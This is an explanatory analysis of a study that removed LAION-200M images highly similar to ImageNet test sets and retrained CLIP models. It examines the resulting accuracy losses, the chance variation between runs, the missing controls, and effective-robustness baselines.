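The researchers applied the rule to each of the six test sets separately and named the resulting training sets after them: sketch-pruned, r-pruned and so on. A seventh, combined-pruned, meets the limits for all six at once. The table shows how many images were removed to make each training set. The fourth column gives the share of test images with a closer match in LAION-200M than in ImageNet-Train. Only these test images cause deletions, and the last column divides the number of deletions by the number of these images.

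| Test set | LAION images removed | Share of LAION-200M (%) | Test images causing removals (%) | Removals per such image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 4.18 | 97.45 | 168 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 2.87 | 86.74 | 220 |
| ImageNet-Val | 377,340 | 0.19 | 14.88 | 51 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 0.14 | 35.48 | 77 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 0.13 | 61.62 | 23 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 0.07 | 45.53 | 41 |
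| All six (combined-pruned) | 12,352,759 | 6.18 | – | – |

The last column understates how many LAION images lie above a typical limit, since an image that exceeds the limits of several test images counts only once, but it still differs clearly between test sets. For ObjectNet, where LAION's lead over ImageNet-Train is slight, the rule removes only 23 images per test image that causes removals. For ImageNet-R the figure is 220, which is higher than for ImageNet-Sketch. The rule removes more images in total for ImageNet-Sketch because that set has more test images and a larger share of them cause removals.

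For each of the four sets of photographs, the rule removes less than 0.2% of LAION-200M. So few images can't have contributed much to CLIP's accuracy on those sets unless some had an outsized effect. The real tests of the hypothesis are therefore ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and the combined set.

The numbers of LAION images removed for each of the six test sets add up to about 15.1 million, but pruning for all six together removes only 12.4 million, because many images exceed the limits for more than one test set. Even if every image removed for the four photographic sets were also removed for another set, at least 1.7 million images would have to be highly similar to both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. That is at least 30% of the images the rule removes for ImageNet-R, which is unsurprising because ImageNet-R also contains sketches.

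The combined deletion leaves 187,471,515 LAION images. The deletion is about a quarter the size of the smallest near-pruning cut, the 50 million images that *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) also removed from LAION-200M.

The study's results table lists 200,966,589 images for LAION-200M plus ImageNet-Train, but the sizes of the two sets add up to 201,105,441. The difference of 138,852 is exactly the number of images removed for ImageNet-A, so the table probably shows the size of the a-pruned set by mistake. Even if the unpruned model had trained on that smaller set, the missing 0.07% of the data is unlikely to have affected the comparison.

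### What the rule equalises

The rule requires only that each test image be exactly as similar to its closest image in the pruned LAION set as it is to its closest image in ImageNet-Train.

Suppose the closest ImageNet-Train image to a violin sketch has a similarity of 0.62, and the next closest 0.55. A pruned LAION with ten thousand images at 0.61 has the same similarity gap as ImageNet-Train, even though it contains far more images that resemble the sketch. The pruned sets do hold many more images just under the limits than ImageNet-Train does. The researchers used only the nearest neighbour for simplicity and note that the definition extends easily to the k nearest. Matching the ten nearest, for example, would lower each limit to the similarity of the tenth-closest ImageNet-Train image, so the rule would delete more of LAION.

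Combined-pruned also has almost 150 times as many images as ImageNet-Train and covers far more than 1,000 classes. Its captions are whatever text people wrote on their web pages, while the ImageNet photographs have one fixed sentence per class. The researchers kept these differences on purpose, because they wanted to know whether a large web dataset still produces a robust model when its closest images to the test sets are no closer than ImageNet-Train's. If they had matched the size, classes and captions too, they would no longer have been testing a large web dataset.

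The rule also keeps some near-copies of test images. Where ImageNet-Train contains a near-duplicate of a test image, the similarity limit is close to 1, so the rule may keep a LAION image that is almost as similar. ImageNet-Train has too few near-duplicates of sketches and renditions for this to affect the results.

The rule depends more seriously on how the similarity score weighs content against style. It uses only the order in which LAION and ImageNet images rank by closeness to a test image, so it wouldn't matter if the encoder's scores were all too high by the same amount. But if the encoder gave content more weight, an ImageNet photograph of a violin would rank very close to a test sketch of one, the limit would be high, and many drawings would survive. If it gave style more weight, a drawing of a lamp might rank above the violin photograph, and the rule would delete drawings of all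 sorts of things. The number of images removed, and how hard the test is for CLIP, therefore depend on how ViT-B/16+ weighs content against style.

### Why ImageNet sets the limit

The rule works with any small training set and any test set that differs from it. To illustrate this, the researchers also compared similarity gaps on CelebA, using celebrities without eyeglasses as the training set and celebrities with eyeglasses as the test set. On Waterbirds, they used 7,051 pictures of birds against land backgrounds and 4,737 against water.

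The retraining experiments use ImageNet for several reasons. People can see the shift from a photograph of a dog to a sketch of one, but it is unclear what distribution shift separates Flickr30k from MS-COCO, two collections of captioned photographs. Those two collections also test image retrieval, which is very sensitive to the captions, so analyzing images alone would not be enough. A ViT-B/32 CLIP model's accuracy is only 7.45% on iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras) and 12.96% on FMoW (satellite images), which leaves little performance to explain. CLIP's striking results had also been on ImageNet's shifted test sets.

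These are reasonable grounds for choosing the test sets, and the limits follow naturally from that choice. But a limit taken from ImageNet-Train measures how far that collection of photographs is from a sketch, not how far a training set must be from sketches for them to be new to a model.

### Why the researchers did not remove whole domains

Removing every sketch from LAION, not only those that exceed a limit, would be a more direct way to make sketches new to CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered this but decided against it. It would require a classifier that labels every LAION image as a sketch or not with almost no errors, because any sketch it missed would stay in the training data.

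They also doubted that the domain has a clear boundary. It is unclear, for example, whether "sketches" should include tattoos, a photograph of a mug with a small drawing on it, or kinds of sketch that never occur in ImageNet-Sketch. The boundary is even less clear for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs picked for being hard. They concluded that a fair test of this kind was not feasible and stated that they did not claim to have run one.

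The objection is convincing for ImageNet-A but weaker for sketches, because an experimenter doesn't have to decide every borderline case. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION-200M into photographs and renditions in 2024, they added a third category, "ambiguous", for images with elements of both or neither. People labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand to train and check the classifiers, mainly by asking whether an image preserved fine texture or simplified it. The team then set the classifiers to accept an image as a photograph or a rendition only at a confidence level that gave 98% precision on a set of labelled images. A mug with a drawing on it can be classed as ambiguous, and the model trains only on clear photographs. This leaves a much smaller training set, about 57 million photographs out of 200 million images.

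## Accuracy after retraining on the pruned data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained both CLIP encoders from scratch on each pruned set, so the models were not trained on the deleted images. Fine-tuning an existing CLIP model would have taken less compute, but that model would already have learned from those images.

The researchers trained sixteen models for this experiment. For each of the seven pruned sets and the unpruned data, they trained one model with ImageNet-Train added and one without it. Each model was a ViT-B/32, a transformer that reads an image as a grid of 32-by-32-pixel patches. Training ran for 32 epochs (full passes through the training set) with 33,600 image-caption pairs per batch, and took several days per model on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. The learning rate and other settings came from OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP's training.

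Because the number of epochs was fixed, models with fewer images also got less training. Training works out to about 191,500 weight updates on the unpruned data with ImageNet-Train and about 179,800 on combined-pruned, or 6% fewer. A pruned model could therefore score slightly lower than the baseline regardless of which images were removed.

### Accuracy on the six test sets

The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in percent, of four of the models trained on data that included ImageNet-Train. The baseline was also trained on all of LAION-200M.

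| Training set | ImageNet-Val | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.66 | 59.70 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 43.99 |
| sketch-pruned | 68.34 | 59.52 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 44.12 |
| r-pruned | 68.71 | 59.60 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 45.08 |
| combined-pruned | 68.05 | 58.61 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 44.39 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy on that dataset by 5.43 percentage points, or 10.8% of the baseline's accuracy. Pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.42 points, or 4.7%. The combined-pruned model, which was trained without 12.4 million of LAION's images, scored 6.09 points below the baseline on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.02 points below it on ImageNet-R. It still classified 44% of the sketches correctly among 1,000 classes, keeping 88% of the baseline's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch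 and 93% on ImageNet-R.

The losses are too large for copies alone to explain, so some of the other images that the rule deleted were also useful. The sketch-pruned model scored 5.43 points below the baseline on sketches, which is about 2,760 more errors, but only 1,553 sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M. Even if the baseline had classified all 1,553 correctly and the pruned model none, more than a thousand of the additional errors would be on sketches with no near-duplicate. The same holds for ImageNet-R, where the r-pruned model got about 1,030 fewer images right and only 297 have near-duplicates.

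The size of the measured losses depends on the baseline. Adding ImageNet-Train to LAION-200M made the training set only 0.6% larger but raised accuracy by 6.54 points on ImageNet-Val, 5.54 on ImageNet-V2, 1.60 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.27 on ImageNet-R. The sketch-pruned model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 5.43 points below that of the model trained on LAION-200M plus ImageNet-Train, but 3.83 points below that of the model trained on LAION-200M alone, because the added ImageNet photographs make up for part of the loss.

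### How much the scores vary by chance

Two CLIP models trained on the same data will usually get slightly different scores, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. The standard way to measure this variation is to train the same model several times. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report one run for each training set, so any estimate of the variation has to come from another source.

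Pruning for ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet removed less than 0.2% of LAION-200M in each case, so these four models and the baseline trained on almost the same images. If removing so few images has almost no effect, the five models can be treated as repeated runs, and the differences between their scores show roughly how much a score can vary by chance.

The researchers write that these four deletions changed accuracy by less than 1%, relative to the baseline, on all six test sets. But in their table, five of the 24 results moved by more than that, and a sixth moved by almost exactly 1%. On ObjectNet, the v2-pruned model scored 45.33% against the baseline's 43.99%, a relative rise of 3.0%, and the val-pruned model rose by 2.5%. On ImageNet-A, the objectnet-pruned model fell by 2.7%. There is no obvious reason why deleting images close to ImageNet-V2 would make a model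 better at ObjectNet, so chance is the more likely explanation.

They also write that the combined-pruned model is below the baseline on all six test sets, but its accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 43.99% to 44.39%. This increase is well within the variation among the five models and gives no reason to think pruning helped.

The next table compares the scores of combined-pruned, in percent, with the range among the five nearly identical models. The last two columns give the same comparison for the models trained without ImageNet-Train.

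| Test set | Five models, with ImageNet-Train | combined-pruned, with ImageNet-Train | Five models, without | combined-pruned, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 68.62–68.85 | 68.05 | 62.12–62.49 | 61.50 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.37–60.05 | 58.61 | 53.83–54.76 | 53.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.58–50.45 | 44.12 | 48.38–49.03 | 41.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.44–72.90 | 67.88 | 72.15–72.90 | 67.25 |
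| ImageNet-A | 22.70–23.47 | 22.15 | 21.45–22.64 | 21.72 |
| ObjectNet | 43.73–45.33 | 44.39 | 42.79–44.80 | 42.23 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the accuracies of the five models differ by at most 0.87 points. The sketch-pruned, r-pruned and combined-pruned models all lost at least 2.95 points on both sets, with or without ImageNet-Train, which is more than that variation can explain.

The small losses on photographs are less certain. On ImageNet-Val, combined-pruned is about 0.6 points below the lowest of the five models in both versions of the experiment, so it probably got slightly worse there. On ImageNet-V2, it is also below all five models in both versions, but by less than 0.2 points in one of them. The results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet don't agree between the two versions, so they don't support any conclusion about pruning.

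Accuracy on ObjectNet varies most, by 1.6 points in one version and 2.0 in the other. The size of the test set can't be the reason, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 have fewer images and vary less. In the version without ImageNet-Train, the baseline scored 44.80%, higher than every pruned model, including those that lost almost no training data. This looks like a lucky run. Combined-pruned scored 2.57 points below that baseline on ObjectNet, but only about 0.8 below the average of the four barely pruned models. Measured against the same baseline, adding ImageNet-Train appears to have lowered accuracy on ObjectNet by 0.81 points, but the average over all five models in each version rose by about 1.1 points.

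The noise estimate comes from only five models, so the true range may be wider. If all five started from the same random weights, the estimate also leaves out any variation caused by the starting weights. But any real effect of the small deletions would make the estimate too high. These problems probably don't matter for losses of three to six points, but they could easily matter for the half-point losses on ImageNet-Val.

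### The repeat without ImageNet-Train

The added ImageNet photographs might have limited the pruned models' losses, so versions trained without those photographs, but with the same LAION images removed, are a useful check. The baseline, trained on LAION-200M alone, reached 48.61% on ImageNet-Sketch and 72.63% on ImageNet-R. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 43.22% after sketch-pruning, and accuracy on ImageNet-R was 68.28% after r-pruning. The combined-pruned model reached 41.97% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.25% on ImageNet-R. The table gives the losses in percentage points against the matching baseline.

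| Training set | Loss on ImageNet-Sketch, with ImageNet-Train | Loss on ImageNet-Sketch, without | Loss on ImageNet-R, with ImageNet-Train | Loss on ImageNet-R, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketch-pruned | 5.43 | 5.39 | 3.55 | 3.03 |
| r-pruned | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.42 | 4.35 |
| combined-pruned | 6.09 | 6.64 | 5.02 | 5.38 |

The accuracy losses on ImageNet-Sketch hardly depend on whether ImageNet-Train is included. The largest difference is on ImageNet-R, where r-pruning lowers accuracy by 3.42 points with ImageNet-Train and 4.35 without it. This 0.93-point difference is not much larger than the variation between near-identical runs, so it is weak evidence that the added photographs reduced the loss in accuracy.

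Without ImageNet-Train in their training data, the pruned models can also be compared with OpenAI's original ViT-B/32, which trained on a different 400 million images and scores 42.32% on ImageNet-Sketch. The unpruned LAION-200M model scores six points higher than that, and the combined-pruned model scores slightly lower. The order is the same on ImageNet-R, where the unpruned model scores 72.63%, OpenAI's model 69.24% and the combined-pruned model 67.25%. LAION's advantage over OpenAI's data on drawings may have come from the images that the pruning rule deletes. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because OpenAI's training data is private and may contain highly similar images of its own.

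Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in their introduction that pruning "only marginally decreases performance" on the corresponding test sets. That is a fair description for the four sets of photographs and a debatable one for ImageNet-R. On sketches, though, the drop in accuracy is about as large as the gap between two well-known CLIP models trained on different web data.

### Pruning for one test set also lowers accuracy on the other

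With ImageNet-Train in the training data, the model trained without LAION images similar to ImageNet-Sketch scored 69.35% on ImageNet-R, and the model trained without those similar to ImageNet-R scored 69.48%. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch therefore lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R about as much as pruning for ImageNet-R did. Pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 3.29 points, about three-fifths of the drop from pruning for ImageNet-Sketch.

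Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this reasonable because the two test sets overlap in style. Based on the image counts, the two deletions also share at least 1.7 million images and at most 2.8 million (49% of what r-pruning removed).

The sketch-pruned data still contained at least 2.95 million images that counted as highly similar to ImageNet-R. A model trained with those images did no better on ImageNet-R than a model trained without any of them. If the deleted images had helped accuracy only by being close to particular test images, the sketch-pruned model should have kept much of the accuracy lost to r-pruning.

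There are at least two possible explanations. The images that both deletions removed may be the ones that matter most, perhaps because they are clean drawings of common objects with good captions. Or CLIP may learn to recognise drawings from drawings in general, so that losing 8.3 million images, many of them drawings, lowers accuracy on every kind of rendition. If so, similarity to individual test images is partly a proxy for being the same broad kind of image. The accuracies alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

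The effect was weaker but still present when the experiment was repeated without ImageNet-Train. Sketch-pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.03 points and r-pruning by 4.35, so the images closest to ImageNet-R seem to have had some value of their own. Sketch-pruning also removed 45% more images than r-pruning, and in both versions of the experiment it lowered ImageNet-R accuracy less per image removed.

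The losses also aren't additive. If each deletion had an independent effect, the combined-pruned model with ImageNet-Train would have lost about 8.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch from these two alone, but it lost 6.09. Once the sketch-pruned images were gone, deleting another four million lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 0.66 more points, which is within the noise, and on ImageNet-R by 1.47 more points, which is larger than the noise.

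### The missing control

To show that it matters which images are deleted, one would also train a model after deleting the same number at random. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in their earlier experiment, where they deleted 50 million images or more, but they report no such control for the deletions of 8.3, 5.7 and 12.4 million.

Accuracy on photographs partly fills this gap. Sketch-pruning removed 4% of the data and 4% of the training steps, and if that alone were harmful, accuracy on photographs should have fallen too. It fell by 0.32 points on ImageNet-Val with ImageNet-Train and by 0.57 without. Random cuts also left effective robustness unchanged in the experiments that Fang and colleagues relied on, so they should lower accuracy on sketches about as much as on photographs. A random deletion of this size would probably have lowered accuracy on sketches by around half a point,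 about a tenth of the loss that sketch-pruning caused.

A 2024 study by some of the same researchers did include this control. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared each model trained only on photographs with a model trained on an equally large random subset of LAION-200M, at five sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. The control was more necessary than in the earlier study, because training on 57 million images instead of 200 million lowers accuracy by itself.

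A more informative control for the 2023 study would have been to delete 8.3 million drawings that were not highly similar to any test image and keep the ones that were. If accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch had fallen as far as it did in the study, closeness to particular sketches would have had little to do with the loss. If accuracy had hardly changed, the highly similar images would have mattered much more for accuracy than other drawings. A rough version of this control is feasible, since the classifiers from 2024 found at least 16 million renditions in LAION-200M.

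It would also help to know which sketches the pruned models got wrong. Some test sketches had a much closer match in LAION than in ImageNet-Train, and others had only a slightly closer one. If deleting these matches caused the loss, accuracy should have dropped mostly on the first group. An even drop across all sketches would suggest that the model had become worse at drawings in general. The published tables give a single accuracy per model and test set, so checking this would require running the retrained models again.

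### Replication and public data

The repeat without ImageNet-Train is a useful check, but the same team ran it with the same deletions and training code, so it isn't an independent replication. The 2024 study isn't one either, because it sorted the images in three of the pruned sets by style and did not train new models on them.

A replication would have to start from the code, because neither the repository's instructions nor the project page that Mayilvahanan and colleagues maintain lists any retrained models or finished pruned sets. According to the copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the published scripts cover every step, from computing embeddings and deduplicating LAION to finding the similar images and evaluating the trained models. For the 2024 study, by contrast, the researchers promised to publish their LAION subsets and model checkpoints along with the code.

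Without the lists of deleted images, another team can follow the procedure but can't expect to get exactly the same data. More of LAION's links will have failed since the 2023 study downloaded it. Even the same group's LAION-200M had 199,824,274 images in 2023 and 199,663,250 in 2024. That 0.08% difference won't change accuracy much, but a fresh download could be missing many more images, and not necessarily at random.

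Retraining also takes a lot of compute. For the 2024 study, the researchers trained about 28 ViT-B/32 models on parts of LAION-200M in roughly 8,000 GPU hours, or about 290 per model. The models in the 2023 study were trained on nearly all of LAION-200M and would have needed more. Training the baseline and the sketch-pruned model two or three more times each would be the useful addition that needs the least compute, and it would replace the makeshift noise estimate with a proper one.

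## Comparing the pruned models with ImageNet-trained models

The sketch-pruned model still classified 44.78% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. To judge whether that is high, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared it with models trained only on ImageNet. The sketches are about as far from the sketch-pruned data as from ImageNet-Train by the nearest-neighbour measure. If closeness to the test images explained CLIP's accuracy, the two kinds of model should do about equally well on sketches.

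The sketch-pruned CLIP scores 17 points higher than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch but almost 9 points lower on ImageNet-Val. The ResNet's higher accuracy on ordinary photographs probably helps it with sketches too, so a fairer comparison would be with an ImageNet-trained model that is only as accurate on photographs as CLIP. Effective robustness is a way to estimate how such a model would do on sketches.

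### The line that ImageNet models follow

The measure comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and aimed to separate robustness from accuracy. For example, a model that falls from 90% on the standard test to 76% on a shifted one has higher shifted accuracy than a model that falls from 80% to 75%, but it loses 14 points instead of 5.

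They plotted standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for 78 models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that had no special training for robustness. The points fell close to a straight line once both axes used the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. The fitted line gives a prediction β(x) for the shifted accuracy of a model whose standard accuracy is x:

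logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

where w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

An ordinary ImageNet model has a ρ of about zero, and few of the models Taori and colleagues tested did much better. Among those at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the main exceptions on the shifted datasets were trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5.

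Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation on a similar scale. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

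Accuracy on a shifted test set does not always rise linearly with accuracy on the original one. On tissue slides from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. The trend also bends sharply on ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 score near chance, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models.

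### Thirty points above the line

Mayilvahanan and colleagues use a line from Fang and colleagues that predicts an ImageNet-trained model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from its accuracy on ImageNet-Val. They write that for the sketch-pruned model, which scores 68.34% on ImageNet-Val, the line predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model scores 44.78%, about 31 points higher. They conclude that CLIP's performance comes less from high train-test similarity than from the scale and diversity of its training data, which lead it to learn more generalizable features.

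The paper doesn't report how much of CLIP's advantage survived pruning, but this can be calculated from its figures. The unpruned baseline has nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-Val (68.66%) as the sketch-pruned model, so the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about the same accuracy on sketches for both. The baseline's 50.21% on sketches is about 36 points above that line, and the sketch-pruned model keeps about 31 of those points, or 85%. For the combined-pruned model, the share is 83%.

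The 14% prediction is a rounded reading of a line in Fang and colleagues' figures, since they give no table of predictions, and it may be too low. Their classifier trained on ImageNet photographs from Flickr scored 48.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a version trained with more varied cropping and flipping scored 54.3% and 10.7%. A straight line on the logit scale from either classifier to the ResNet-101 gives 19% or 20% at the sketch-pruned model's ImageNet accuracy. A line through two models is crude, so this is only a plausibility check. With a prediction of 19% or 20%, the sketch-pruned model is about 25 points ahead instead of 31 and keeps about 83% of the baseline's advantage. That share barely changes because the same error affects both the pruned model and the baseline.

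The paper gives no prediction for ImageNet-R, but the ResNet-101's accuracy of 39.81% can be used instead. An ImageNet-trained model with CLIP's accuracy on photographs would presumably score lower. The r-pruned model keeps 90% of the baseline's advantage over the ResNet-101, and a lower prediction would raise that share.

The researchers add that the effect is "even higher for other datasets". That may be true of ImageNet-R, but it can't be true of ImageNet-A, where the a-pruned model's total accuracy is only 22.99%. Fang and colleagues report that ImageNet models typically lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2. The v2-pruned model loses 9, so its lead over the line is around 3 points. The 30-point lead applies to drawings and other renditions.

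### Whether five points is a large loss

The 5.43-point loss in accuracy can look large or small depending on the comparison. It is 10.8% of the baseline's accuracy and came from deleting 4% of the images. It is also 15% of the baseline's lead over the ImageNet line.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP's lead on sketches came mainly from highly similar images. If it did, deleting those images should have removed more than half of the lead, but it removed only 15%. For someone assembling a training set, though, it matters more that one image in 24 supplied about a seventh of the lead.

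Deleting images also measures only the part of their contribution that the remaining images can't replace. If a hundred drawings of violins teach CLIP about as much as two hundred, deleting the hundred closest to the test sketches lowers accuracy only slightly, even if CLIP had mostly been learning from those. The 15% is therefore the amount that the highly similar images added to everything else in LAION-200M. Such images might also have been able to produce some of the other 85%.

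### Size, loss and architecture

The models used to fit the line also differ from CLIP in the number of training images, the loss and often the architecture. Earlier work suggests that none of these differences alone lifts a model far above the line. Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture added little robustness beyond what higher accuracy would bring. A ResNet-101 in their collection, trained on the 300 million images of JFT-300M, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a larger training set isn't enough on its own either.

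The most useful evidence about the loss is a CLIP model that Fang and colleagues trained on the same Flickr photographs as their ordinary classifier, with a sentence containing the class name as each caption. The model reached 50.5% accuracy on ImageNet but only 7.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, below the classifier's 10.8%. Using CLIP's training method on ImageNet images therefore didn't reproduce CLIP's accuracy on sketches.

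That evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, mostly at ImageNet's scale, so it can't rule out a combined effect, such as the contrastive loss becoming useful only with hundreds of millions of varied captions. A ViT-B/32 CLIP trained only on ImageNet-Train would have been a cleaner comparison for the pruned models than a line fitted to the results of other people's classifiers, and training it on 1.28 million images would have taken little compute.

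### A line fitted to the other side's home test

The horizontal axis has a more serious problem. ImageNet-Val is in-distribution for the models that define the line, which trained on photographs collected in the same way, but not for a model trained on LAION. Such a model scores lower on ImageNet-Val than it would on a test set drawn from its own training distribution, so the line predicts a low accuracy on sketches, which is part of why the model looks robust.

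Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how much the choice of horizontal axis can matter. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis was ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it was accuracy on a held-out sample of YFCC. The models and their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 were the same in both plots.

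Their remedy uses both standard tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test made from the other training set, the prediction becomes

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the height above the prediction.

They had to build the second test for LAION themselves. They kept images whose text matched exactly one ImageNet class name, and held out 50 images from each class that had at least 100. This gave 20,400 images in 408 classes, and nobody checked the labels by hand. They then fitted the plane to 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION images, and 56 trained on mixtures of the two.

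On ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 28% of the variation among these models, and the two accuracies together explained 94%. On ImageNet-R, the corresponding figures were 22% and 98%. The table shows average effective robustness, in percentage points, for the 14 LAION models and for larger ViT-B/32 CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Shi and colleagues downloaded the larger models and left them out of the fit.

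| Shifted test set | Small LAION models, ImageNet only | Small LAION models, both tests | LAION-400M ViT-B/32, ImageNet only | LAION-400M ViT-B/32, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 6.94 | −1.35 |

The LAION-400M models are the same type as those in the pruning study. Their 38.92-point lead on sketches disappears once the prediction includes accuracy on LAION images, while about 7 points of their lead on ImageNet-R remain. The sketch lead isn't directly comparable with the 36 points calculated above, because Shi and colleagues scored only classes present in all their tests and fitted a single line to all 107 models.

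I am a little suspicious of how well this works, because accuracy on a LAION test is high for LAION models and low for ImageNet models, so adding it to the prediction will account for almost any difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. The mixed models make it less likely that this alone explains the fit, because they fall between the two groups and also fit the plane. The LAION-400M result is stronger evidence, since those models were not used in the fit and were trained on far more data than any that were.

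### What this does to the 85%

The pruning study's data show the axis problem on a small scale. Adding ImageNet-Train to LAION-200M raised accuracy by 6.54 points on ImageNet-Val and by 1.60 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Based on the crude line from earlier, a gain of that size on ImageNet-Val should come with a gain of about 4 points on ImageNet-Sketch. By the usual measure, the model therefore became less robust even though its accuracy rose on both tests, because its training data had become more similar to ImageNet-Val.

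Mayilvahanan and colleagues report no accuracy on a LAION test set, so nobody can place their models on the plane from the published tables. Sketch-pruning barely changed accuracy on ImageNet-Val, so it would probably barely change accuracy on a general LAION test too. The plane would then predict nearly the same accuracy on sketches for the baseline and the sketch-pruned model. If the baseline sits near the plane, as the LAION-400M models do, the pruned model would be about 5 points below it. The 85% would then be meaningless, because the baseline would have no advantage for the pruned model to keep 85% of.

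The comparison supports the simpler claim that nearest-neighbour similarity can't fully explain the difference between the models. Two training sets with about the same similarity gap to the sketches gave models 17 points apart on ImageNet-Sketch, and the lower-scoring model did better on photographs. This conclusion doesn't depend on a fitted line or plane. The claim that CLIP learned more *generalizable* features is weaker, since I would expect any model that classifies LAION's images well to be roughly 30 points above the ImageNet line.

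Whether the plane is the fairer baseline depends on what the LAION test contains. Shi and colleagues assume that LAION's images are closer to ImageNet's than sketches are, and they acknowledge that the shifted tests may be less unfamiliar to models trained on web data. But a random sample of LAION would include some renditions. A high score on such a test would partly reflect an ability to recognise drawings, so a prediction based on it would remove some of the ability that the comparison was meant to measure. A LAION test made only of photographs would avoid this. The 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead restricted the training data to photographs, and of all the LAION subsets it compared, the photographs alone gave the lowest effective robustness on renditions.

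## Drawings and sketches that remained in the pruned data

The pruning rule depends only on the closest image and not on style, so a subset of LAION can meet all 50,889 limits for ImageNet-Sketch and still contain millions of sketches.

### Images just under the limit

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how near each remaining image was to being deleted. They call the quantity normalised similarity. For a training image x whose closest test image is t, it is

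n(x) = s(t, x) / θ(t)

where θ(t) is the limit for t, meaning its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet-Train. If a violin sketch has a limit of 0.62, a LAION image with a similarity of 0.60 to it has a normalised similarity of 0.97. The rule deletes anything above 1.

The researchers describe the denominator differently, almost certainly by mistake, as the test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-200M before pruning. No value could then exceed 1, because no LAION image is closer to t than its nearest neighbour, yet their next sentence explains that the rule removes the images above 1. Their counts don't fit that description either. A typical sketch has a limit of about 0.65 and a similarity of about 0.8 to its nearest LAION neighbour. With 0.8 as the denominator, the values for the images left after pruning would mostly stop at around 0.81, and few would reach the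 0.9 that the researchers use as their cut-off for "close to the limit".

The table shows how many images pass 0.9 in each pruned version of LAION and in ImageNet-Train. The ratios are calculated from the counts.

| Test set | Pruned LAION, above 0.9 | ImageNet-Train, above 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 68 |
| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 61 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 30 |
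| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 6 |
| ImageNet-Val | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4 |

For the two test sets of drawings and other renditions, which matter most to the experiment, pruned LAION has over 60 times as many of these images as ImageNet-Train. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give a range of 5 to 20 times, but only two of the six test sets fall within it.

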